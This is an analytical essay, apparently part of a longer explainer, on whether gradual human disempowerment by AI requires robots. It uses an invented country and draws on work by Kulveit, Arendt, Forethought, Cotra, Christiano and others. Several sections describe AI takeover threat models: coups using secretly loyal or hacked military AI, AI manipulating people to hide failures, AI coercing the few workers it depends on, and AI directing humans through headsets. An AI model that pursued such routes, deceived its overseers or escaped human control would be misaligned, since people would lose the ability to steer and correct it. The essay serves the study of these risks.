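# Does Gradual Human Disempowerment Require Robots?

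## The question and the thesis behind it

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental, and possibly irreversible, loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. The term dates from January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasted this process with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems take power suddenly. The paper describes firms, ministries and armies handing over tasks one by one to AI that does them better or more cheaply. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but after enough steps people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

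However, much of the work that keeps a country going is physical, such as laying cable, driving lorries, lifting patients and guarding ministries. Cognitive automation means AI doing work that needs no body, such as planning, management, law and software; physical automation means machines doing the rest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, expects physical jobs to last longer (Fortune, 2025). There may therefore be an automation gap of unknown length between the automation of most cognitive work and that of most physical work. The question is whether cognitive automation could disempower people on its own, or whether people keep enough leverage to prevent this for as long as institutions need their physical labour.

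### Why institutions serve people

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the fit between what a system does and what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole economies, cultures and states. In their view, people keep these aligned partly through explicit means, such as voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly implicitly, because institutions depend on human labor. Factories need workers and ministries need clerks, so both have some stake in people being healthy, educated and willing to work. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, which makes the effect on alignment hard to see and even harder to measure.

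They offer two figures for the economy. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. People earn by working, and their spending steers production towards what they want. If AI does the work, wages stop funding that spending. Household spending power then declines unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, and firms turn to serving whoever has the money. The figures show how much of the economy consists of payments to workers and spending by consumers, but they are at best a rough guide to people's influence, since a warehouse worker whose pay is counted in the 60 per cent may have no say in how the warehouse runs.

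States depend on citizens not only for money but also to staff the administration, obey most laws without being forced to, and fight. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues treat this dependence as a key reason why states became more inclusive and responsive. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and runs a podcast.

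The closest test case is the rentier state, which relies more on outside income, typically from oil, than on taxing its citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and it has less reason to listen to anyone else. Jan Kulveit expects states that rely on income from AI to change in the same way. He told CBS News, for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most citizens' taxes and votes. Duvenaud says Saudi Arabia fits this pattern, since well-connected people there get comfortable posts and lose them if they make trouble, but he also offers Norway as an exception. Norway has oil too, but its strong democratic government managed to commit itself to sharing the wealth, at least for the short and medium term. The comparison therefore supports a tendency that older institutions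 can resist.

Oil states also bear on whether disempowerment requires robots. They stopped depending on their citizens' taxes without automating anything, and they tend towards autocracy even though their ports, building sites and barracks still need people. Someone who thinks physical work gives people leverage can answer that these governments pay their soldiers well precisely because they still need them.

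Competition would push a country from oil-state tendencies to something worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms that adopt AI because their rivals have, states that adopt it because they fear other states, and investors who prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. Expectations also contribute early, because few people will train for a trade they think is about to vanish. Nor can one part of society be relied on to correct another. A government that supports its unemployed citizens with taxes on AI profits protects their income but makes them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on influencing a culture in which AI already produces much of what people read and watch. All of this could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

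### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues define it, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, through capital, redistribution or a basic income, but labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and people's part in economic and political decisions shrinks with it. Elections continue, but politicians take AI advice on which laws to pass and how to word them. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, and a state that no longer needs its people comes to treat them as a nuisance or a threat.

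Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, raised the natural objection that if people own the AI systems, the profits flow back to people. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed most of the new wealth. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever. This leaves the absolute version of the thesis weaker than the relative one.

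The absolute version also depends more on physical automation. To compete with people for farmland and electricity on a scale that threatens their survival, AI-run businesses would need an enormous amount of digging, building and wiring. If people still do that work, the businesses have to keep them fed. They would have no such need to feed former office workers, so absolute disempowerment could in principle affect only part of a population.

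### Labour, cognition and the missing robots

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how much of this requires robots. They refer throughout to human "labor and cognition" together, and the 60 per cent covers work that is "both manual and cognitive". The version they presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, also pairs the two. They sketch a simple model in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then crash before machines can do every task. The model puts all tasks in a single pool, so it does not separate physical tasks, such as repairing a burst water main, from cognitive ones, such as preparing a tax return.

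Their reasons for expecting the collapse mostly concern software. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. They argue that AI differs because it may match or outdo people across "nearly all cognitive domains", leaving no more complex work to move on to. They also stress that a trained AI system can run in a thousand places for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Robots can't be copied this way, because someone has to build, ship and repair each one. A reader could therefore accept nearly everything in this part of the argument and still expect physical jobs such as plumbing to last a long time.

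Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what rulers can do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might remove this check, partly through surveillance, which is cognitive work, and partly through "autonomous military units", which are robots. They also quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which human extinction follows the automation of industries that can together sustain an economy without people. Those industries would have to include mines, power stations and factories.

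Duvenaud's remarks to 80,000 Hours support both answers. He said he would not be "very scared of a machine government" if people were still indispensable in some important roles. He recalled the truckers who drove to Canada's capital over a vaccine rule and sat there honking for weeks, and added that in the future no one will have big trucks. Taken at face value, this means the danger depends on physical automation, because a government that needs truckers has to put up with them. But he also described politicians who gradually become passthroughs for systems like ChatGPT, which requires no robots. CBS News combines physical and office automation in its example of a hammer manufacturer whose rival buys robots to make the hammers and AI agents to run the business side, so the manufacturer's owner has to replace everyone. Real firms, though, may well get the agents years before the robots.

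### A country with AI in every office

To keep the two kinds of automation apart, imagine a country called Lowmark, where AI does the work in every office. It plans production, screens loans, drafts laws, schedules trains, edits the news and prepares court judgments. Elections still take place on schedule, and ministers, judges and chief executives keep their posts and sign what the AI prepares. These are AI-run institutions, meaning that AI makes most of the decisions, whoever holds the title. People still stock the warehouses, drive the lorries, maintain the power lines, police the streets and serve in the army, though their instructions now come mostly from software. The only robots are the industrial kind that factories already use.

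Invented figures can show how far the thesis has come true in Lowmark. Suppose that wages used to make up 60 per cent of its national income, as in the United States, that office workers earned half of that, and that nothing else has changed. Thirty points of national income have then moved from salaries to the owners of the AI systems. The treasury taxes those profits instead of the salaries, and the former clerks are left with their votes, savings and any state benefits. The other 30 points still go to workers who could bring the country to a halt by striking.

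When those people refuse to work, who is hurt and how quickly depends on the kind of work they do. Production workers make goods, and when they stop, their employer loses sales, often only once stocks run out. Robots have advanced furthest in this kind of work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics' count of 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and warns against reading it as a count of autonomous machines. Logistics workers move goods between firms, so a stoppage at one port or depot can hold up many employers at once. Infrastructure workers maintain the grid, the water supply and the data centres. Lowmark's offices depend on their work, although a well-built network might keep running for some time before anyone noticed they had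 stopped.

Governments rely on police and soldiers to make everyone else comply. A government might survive a long strike in its hammer factories but fall within days if its soldiers refused orders. The incentive to replace people is strong here too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that an arms race will push military leaders to replace human operators with faster and potentially cheaper systems.

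No single invention looks likely to automate all of this at once. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scored occupations on 16 robotic capabilities, then removed the capabilities one at a time to see how the ranking changed. Physical collaboration and assistance, locomotion over terrain, grasping and handling, and reasoning about tasks had the largest effects, but no single removal changed the ranking significantly. Exposure came from a broad range of capabilities. The scores measure which jobs robotics could reach, not when it would reach them. Still, the results suggest that Lowmark would stop needing human bodies in some jobs before others, perhaps in warehouse aisles long before flooded basements.

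### Three senses of "required"

Whether Lowmark's people can lose power without robots depends on what robots would be required for. They might be required for disempowerment to begin, for it to run to completion, or for it to become irreversible. Someone could consistently think that disempowerment can begin without robots but can't be completed or become irreversible without them.

Robots hardly seem necessary for disempowerment to begin. Lowmark's treasury already no longer depends on its clerks, much as an oil state's treasury doesn't depend on its taxpayers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants today, places the start even earlier, because people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Anyone who thinks robots are required even at this stage has to show that the influence office workers lose passes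 to warehouse workers and soldiers, so that humans as a whole lose none. That could happen, but the clerks losing influence would not be enough to cause it.

Completion requires more, and how much more depends on the degree of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment would be complete in Lowmark once people's choices no longer affected what its institutions did, even if everyone lived comfortably. Absolute disempowerment would be complete once those institutions could let people starve without being worse off themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future course of AI, describes the extreme case in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Her "self-sufficient AI" combines AI systems with mines, factories, chip plants and the robots to operate them, and needs no cognitive or physical input from people to keep growing. It would keep its own power stations running even if a plague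 killed everyone. Her definition includes robots, and Lowmark is nowhere near meeting it.

Physical work may never be fully automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper on economic growth, proves that people will go on doing some of it indefinitely under a certain condition. The condition applies to a physical task that is an essential bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Let α be the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour in that task, L the labour that an efficient economy would devote to it in the long run, and Q the most computing power the economy will ever have. If αL is greater than Q, the task cannot be fully automated and some people keep doing it. The result depends on Q being finite and α staying high, and cheaper robots would weaken it. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that people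 have work. Lowmark's lorry drivers could remain irreplaceable for a century while software chose their routes and no human examined the company's plans.

Disempowerment in Lowmark could become irreversible even though human technicians control the switches and human soldiers could walk into the ministries, because people might no longer know how to run the country themselves. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who let agents exercise their skills for them lose those skills and come to rely on the agents. After twenty years, Lowmark's electricians could still cut the power to the government's servers. But if nobody remembered how to pay the pensions, route the trains or balance the grid without those servers, the electricians and their neighbours would be among the first to suffer.

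## The view that people keep control while institutions need their bodies

Lowmark's electricians could cut the power to the government's servers, though they would suffer if they did. Its drivers could leave the shops empty, and its soldiers could stay in barracks. The best argument that disempowerment requires capable robots starts from this ability to refuse. However good the software in the offices becomes, people can refuse to carry out its decisions as long as that work takes human bodies.

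### Power as obedience

The idea that rulers depend on their subjects' obedience is centuries old. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which appeared in 1576, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant falls once people stop supporting him, even if no one attacks him. He asked his readers where a tyrant gets the feet that trample their cities, if not from the readers themselves. He argued that a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's rule, from a few favourites down to thousands of minor officials, keeps him safe, and that armed guards do not.

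The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a more general version of this point in the 18th century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he was surprised by how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that the governed always have force on their side, so their rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true of the most despotic and military governments as well as the freest.

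In *On Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that better weapons don't free rulers from this dependence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on weapons and other implements, so up to a point it doesn't require large numbers of people. Governments have always had far better weapons than their opponents, she observed, but these help only while soldiers and police are prepared to use them. Once the soldiers stop obeying, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. She saw the same dependence in the French student revolt of 1968, when President Charles de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and won their support with concessions. She remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

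Arendt argued that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. The only exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would eliminate the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), a magazine version of the essay, quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but armies still recruit people more than half a century later.

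Her exception covers only killing, and rulers need people's bodies for other work too. A man with a push button could destroy a rebellious city, but he would still need people to grow his food and repair his robots. The farmers could still stop work, though robots would be standing over them. He could do without the farmers only if he also had robots that could farm.

Arendt was less hopeful than La Boétie about what refusal can achieve. She wrote that violence can always destroy power, and that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if it had faced Stalin's Russia instead of Britain. But she also thought rule by terror damages itself. She found the most compelling explanation for the Soviet Union's retreat from Stalin's methods to be that officials realised carrying on would paralyse the whole country. If she was right, even people too frightened to rebel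 have some leverage, because a terrorised country works badly.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the theory gives an argument with four premises:

1. Firms, governments and armies need physical work to keep going.
2. Only people can do much of that work.
3. People can withhold it.
4. They would withhold it before they lost control.

If all four premises are true, people can't lose control of their institutions until robots make the second one false. Disempowerment might begin in offices, but people who do physical work would stop it before it was complete.

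The first premise is hard to dispute, since even a government run entirely by software needs electricity and somewhere to put its servers. The second holds today, but it can mislead, because people may lose much of their leverage long before the last physical job is automated. Suppose partial automation cuts the number of workers a mine needs from 1,000 to 20. The mine still can't operate without people, but 20 miners are easier to bribe, watch or replace than 1,000.

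The third premise is true in the sense that any one worker can refuse to work. But refusing matters only if enough people do it together and can withstand the consequences. A striking driver in Lowmark loses his pay, and the country has plenty of former clerks who could learn to drive. Strikes have forced governments to back down and soldiers have refused to fire on crowds, so people do sometimes refuse together, but nothing guarantees that they will.

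The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. It requires people to notice a loss that happens in small, sensible steps, agree that it is a loss, and act while they still can. The workers with the most leverage may also have the least reason to complain. Wages rise before they crash in the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, and an electrician who is paid well may not care who drafts the laws.

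Strikers would also need to know whom to strike against. Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system so intricate that no one in it can be held responsible, and she considered it the most tyrannical form of government for that reason. Responsibility is even harder to assign in Lowmark, where ministers sign what the software prepares. If a strike forced a minister to withdraw a law, the same software would probably draft the replacement. Workers can therefore stop an institution without being able to steer it, and they would need to do both to keep control.

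A defender could drop the fourth premise and rely on anticipation instead. Rulers know that they need drivers and soldiers, so they avoid provoking them, and nobody has to notice anything or go on strike. This is more plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Rulers who fear a strike have a reason to keep drivers fed, paid and reasonably content, but not to let them decide anything that the drivers don't already care about. Anticipation could therefore protect physical workers from absolute disempowerment while relative disempowerment continued.

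### Robots in scenarios of AI takeover

Some of the best-known work on AI and political power takes robots for granted. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a country. A coup is sudden, unlike gradual disempowerment, but it faces the same obstacle of needing other people's cooperation. The report notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, which spreads power through society.

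Forethought avoids this obstacle by assuming that AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, for example by controlling robots that "fully replace human soldiers and manual labourers". It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 once production grows, though it concedes that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress. With such robots, a plotter doesn't have to win over any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience may also fail, because AI workers can replace the strikers.

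The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could have the army's AI systems built to obey him personally, a developer could give them a secret loyalty, or someone could hack them. These three require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons. In the fourth, a small group secretly builds its own force, using AI that can both design and manufacture the weapons. Forethought's scenarios therefore usually depend on robots to make human refusal irrelevant.

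Forethought also argues that AI could make conventional coups and the slow dismantling of democracy more likely even if armies never deploy it. In one invented example, a head of state has sole use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in persuasion, political strategy and law. His party wins by landslides, he watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively, and he blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that he ordered himself. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition. His soldiers and lorry drivers could have refused to cooperate, but too few wanted to. The example depends on AI being extremely persuasive, but it describes a case in which the first three premises hold and the fourth fails.

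Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, was more cautious when he spoke to Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Filan asked whether a leader could stage such a coup merely by having better AI than everyone else, without AI loyal to him throughout the government and army. Davidson called this "a lot less clear". He thought the leader would mostly use his advantage to get loyal systems deployed. He also described an alternative in which a group of automated factories makes drones or other weapons, which is again physical automation.

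Davidson also gave the example of Ghana, where military officers once seized power but dissatisfaction spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government. He explained that the officers needed the rest of society to cooperate to keep the country functioning, whereas a future ruler might replace uncooperative people with sufficiently powerful AI. The case fits the view that people keep control while rulers need them. But the people whose cooperation mattered included officials and managers as well as manual workers, and cognitive automation could replace many of them.

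The robots in these scenarios don't have to replace everyone. Davidson told Filan that robot soldiers replacing human ones one for one were "just a simplification", and that he expected hundreds of specialised systems controlling different equipment. He also thought that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only about a tenth of the AI systems, if the rest did nothing in a crisis. If so, a coup might require robots, but far fewer than it would take to run a country without people.

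In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the need for human bodies as a real check. He mostly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but thinks they neglected people's ability to rebel physically. Dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to produce and fight, and to worry about revolt. He expects this protection to fade because, he writes, the system needs people around to do the work only "for now."

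Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is hard, but thought that people could irrecoverably lose control in one to five years. Mowshowitz agrees that the two events could well come at different times. On this account, the lack of robots delays extinction but doesn't prevent the loss of control that leads to it.

### The people who keep AI running

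AI's physical needs also support the view. AI runs on chips that sit in buildings and consume electricity, so if AI-run institutions let their workers starve, the servers would eventually fail too. In an early 2026 essay, Cotra described what robots would have to do to sustain a "self-sufficient AI", which would not depend on human workers. They would have to maintain the buildings and the power supply. For the AI to grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

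Even AI that was able to do all this might still depend on people. Cotra points out that people might keep building and maintaining power plants after AI became capable of it. If those people suddenly died, the AI systems could struggle to produce enough robots before the grid failed. She doubts this would last, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

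In Asterisk, Cotra debated when AI would become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. She thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw some chance that it would never happen. He had visited a company whose pavement delivery robots already worked well, and six years later they still weren't everywhere. He also argued that robots have to be durable, because one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't pay for itself. Cotra replied that robots' main weakness was probably their brains, which better AI would fix.

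Lee and Cotra also disagreed about how hard it would be to replace what workers know. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He suggested that restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expected that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, or that AI would work it out by trial and error. If Lee is right, chip factories could still need their technicians even if robots could do the manual work.

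The number of people needed matters as well as the date. Cotra guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to keep AI going, and she wanted someone to map what they do. Lee thought the number would stay high because the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of a job that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. A refusal by tens of millions of people would be very hard to work around. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra warned, an AI system seeking control might need to coerce or persuade only a few people, and it would make no difference if everyone else refused to cooperate.

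AI's need for upkeep gives it a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it would stop working without us, but that need doesn't put people in charge. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Elsewhere, she says that taking over would be trivial at a much later stage, when every country relies on an entirely automated military. On her account, robots would make a takeover easier but aren't strictly necessary.

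In Asterisk, she and Lee roughly agreed that control without robots could involve people wearing cameras and earpieces while AI told them exactly what to do. Lee thought an AI model could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, provided that people were willing. He didn't think they would put up with it, and he hoped they wouldn't. The claim that people would refuse is the fourth premise again, and he offered no further argument for it.

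### The masters' advantage

Arendt herself gives the main reply to this view, on the same page where she discusses robot soldiers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, she wrote, yet the masters ruled them. She attributed this to the masters' "superior organization of power", meaning that they stood together, rather than to superior weapons. In a footnote she cites the Greek writer Xenophon, who praised the city-state because it let citizens act as bodyguards to one another against slaves and criminals.

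The masters needed the slaves' bodies every day, but this didn't give the slaves control. The slaves outnumbered their masters but couldn't act together as well as their masters could. Organising people is largely cognitive work, such as keeping track of them, spotting trouble early and deciding whom to send where. Cognitive AI could do this work without robots. In Lowmark, the software that schedules the lorries could identify drivers who had started to meet after work and put them on different routes. Each driver could still refuse an order, but a large institution can easily cope with refusals that come one at a time.

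Arendt's account of terror supports the same conclusion. She argued that terror works only when people are too isolated to organise. Police states kept people isolated by using so many informers that anyone they met might be one. Software that reads messages and listens to calls could do much of the informers' work, and might also make La Boétie's thousands of minor officials unnecessary. A ruler would then depend on fewer people, even if robots had replaced no soldiers or drivers.

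But the masters' organisation was made up of people with bodies and weapons. Software can tell Lowmark's police where the drivers are meeting, but the police have to go there. A government without robots would therefore still need a loyal minority of people, who would keep some leverage because the government needed them. Arendt thought that a tyrant's helpers could be "rather restricted" in number, and good organisation might reduce that number further. So the reply is more convincing as an account of how most people could lose control than of how everyone could. Drivers could also use AI to plan a strike, unless the government controlled the systems they used, so the rulers would not necessarily be better organised.

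## The view that control of decisions is enough

Unlike Arendt's slave masters, the AI in Lowmark's offices has no body or weapons of its own. But the chief executive of a mining company can open a mine on another continent by approving a budget, and surveyors, lawyers and drillers carry out the work. Presidents start wars in much the same way. Large institutions have nearly always acted on the physical world through other people, so AI that took over their decisions could act through the same people that executives and rulers rely on now.

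In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers the objection that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have no bodies. He answers mainly that such AI could take over robots or build them. But he adds that effective control may not need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The second answer is the one that applies to Lowmark, which has few robots to take over.

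On this view, people can lose the power to steer an institution that still can't run without them. A ship can't leave port without its engineers, but the captain decides where it goes. If software replaced the captain, the ship would need its engineers as much as before, but the software would decide where it went.

Drillers obey the chief executive because her company pays them and because courts and police enforce its contracts. AI has no such backing of its own, so the comparison with executives works best where a human still holds the office and signs what the AI prepares, as in Lowmark.

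### How the idea developed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019, long before anyone used the term gradual disempowerment. Its opening scenario, which involves no robots, is about AI that is extremely good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A company can measure its profits and a police force can measure reported crime, but what people want from them, such as useful products and safe streets, is harder to measure. For a while people notice when a measure no longer reflects what they want, and they correct it. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand those over to AI as well.

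Christiano imagined police forces that keep complaints down by hiding their failures and manipulating citizens. He also imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and want to use the money to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have done so. He expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a while. He thought there might be popular movements for reform, but that they would mostly push in the wrong direction.

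No data supports this scenario, and it depends on AI becoming very good at managing appearances. If that happened, Lowmark's electricians would never have a clear occasion to cut the power or a clear idea of what to demand.

Later in the essay, Christiano described leaders who keep their authority in name but find that they no longer control their institutions. A general might issue an order and see it ignored. The armies and bureaucracies in this scenario had already become more automated, so this part of the essay may rely on machines that fight.

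In an interview with AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast, he gave two reasons why people might be unable to reverse the change. Once they have delegated the world's work to about 100 billion AI "employees", he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the system could clearly stop them if they tried to take it back. People could lack an alternative even without robots, but the system might need robots to stop them, since in Lowmark only human guards could keep a crowd out of a data centre.

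Andrew Critch added an economic mechanism in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going regardless of who carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

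Critch's "production web" begins with software that advises managers. The managers find that it can manage their staff directly, even settling conflicts between them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Critch also wrote a version in which engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and another in which banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards each firm that hands over more decisions, whichever decisions go first.

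However, the production web comes to include companies that can build almost anything with robots, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the human workers at most of its firms. The firms' board members only become unsure whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it after this has happened. Critch therefore shows how the loss of control could start with management software, but robots are already in use by the time he describes people as helpless.

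Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed AI's lack of a body more directly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined AI that could do anything a person can do while working remotely. Using Cotra's earlier estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number of copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

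He argued that AI could be dangerous without bodies because it could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. He compared it to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought we should worry about those people, and therefore about AI in the same position.

The comparison makes it hard to dismiss AI merely because it has no hands, but it doesn't settle how people on Earth would respond. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that his story seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of events. Karnofsky was writing about AI systems that join forces to defeat humanity, whereas gradual disempowerment requires no hostility, so only his point about acting through people applies to it. That point raises the question of how much help AI could buy, for example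 in markets where AI agents hire people.

### AI-directed human labour

Unlike Karnofsky's AI, which has to find its helpers, an employer already has a workforce. In *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought in May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how employers might use that workforce in an arrangement they call AI-directed human labour. They expect it to come before factories that robots run by themselves.

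At the stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, which let AI follow everything they do. The AI gives each worker specific advice in real time. It also uses the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories and industries, and it coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects, changing the plan as the work proceeds. Davidson and Hadshar point out that this "only requires advances in cognitive capabilities". They think employers could in principle introduce it quite quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace. They also expect many people to be doing physical work at this stage, because there is no demand for their mental work.

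Suppose a storm damages a transformer in Lowmark, and someone who was a bank clerk last year comes to repair it. Her headset shows her which bolt to undo and warns her before she touches a live terminal. The same software has already ordered the spare part and rerouted the current. With this help, she can do the repair without the skills it would normally require, and nobody at the scene makes any decisions.

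Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described a similar arrangement on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month. He said the "really scary future" was one in which AI could do everything except physical tasks. People would become "human meat robots," wearing earphones and glasses while a "robot overlord" watched through cameras and drew a box around whatever they were supposed to pick up.

His colleague Sholto Douglas said that acting as very good robots would be the most economically valuable thing people could do in such a world, and that they weren't claiming AI would want this. Douglas expected the period to last only about ten years, though he called it "a pretty terrible decade", because he thought real robots lagged behind mainly for lack of data on human movement.

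Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that the average person might be better off, because wages rise for people whose work complements something as valuable as AI. Al-Sibai's news report for Futurism, *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being "Meat Robots" Controlled by AI*, leaves out this reply and presents Bricken's extreme case as a warning about the near future. Patel and Bricken could both be right, since good wages wouldn't give the people in headsets any more say in what their employers did.

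### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers instead of replacing them with robots. They first estimate that output would roughly double if AI brought all manual workers up to the level of the best. Studies of output within a single firm suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay varies by a similar amount, from $13 to $26 an hour.

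They then add better management, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Finally, they think moving former office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X". Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round down to about 10.

Davidson and Hadshar don't put much weight on the figure. They say they are uncertain how large the gains might be, and Forethought labels the piece a "rough research note" and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also acknowledge in a footnote that making people more productive in this way might reduce their freedom.

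The doubling for individual workers depends on how ability varies. In one of the studies Davidson and Hadshar use, a worker one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9.

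The researcher David Manheim objected that this argument depends on productivity following a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than everyone else, which statisticians call a fat tail, AI could achieve far more by bringing others up to their level. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on differences in productivity, replied that the studies he had seen normally found a bell curve, even when they tried to measure output objectively, with clear exceptions only in relatively elite knowledge work. He conceded that such studies might miss some effects, such as those on team morale. Todd's answer seems right for much physical work, because nobody stacks shelves 20 times faster than the average colleague, even with instructions from a headset.

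Manheim's objection would raise the estimate, but other considerations would lower it. The gains probably overlap, because top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines. Davidson and Hadshar account for the machines by crediting AI with an improvement of only two standard deviations in firm performance, which is 1.7 to 3.7 times according to the research. Extra workers also need extra tools, vehicles and materials to produce more. And manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce wouldn't double even if every office worker switched.

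Less generous figures change the result a lot. With multipliers of 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, and a quarter more people in manual jobs, output grows about 3.2-fold. With multipliers of 2 and 3.7, and twice as many people in manual jobs, it grows almost 15-fold. Even the low figure might be enough to lead to disempowerment, though, because a warehouse company that got three times as much from the same staff would put great pressure on rivals that still left decisions to their supervisors. If the gain were only 10 per cent, many firms might decide that the cameras weren't worth the trouble.

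### Trials of guided physical work

None of these figures comes from workers directed by AI. Researchers have only recently begun to test AI guidance for hands-on tasks, mostly on small groups in laboratories, and the results are mixed.

The least encouraging result comes from a large randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference well within chance. Pooled across all the tasks, the results suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. The participants also decided when to ask for help and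 what to ask, so the trial tested advice on request rather than direction by AI.

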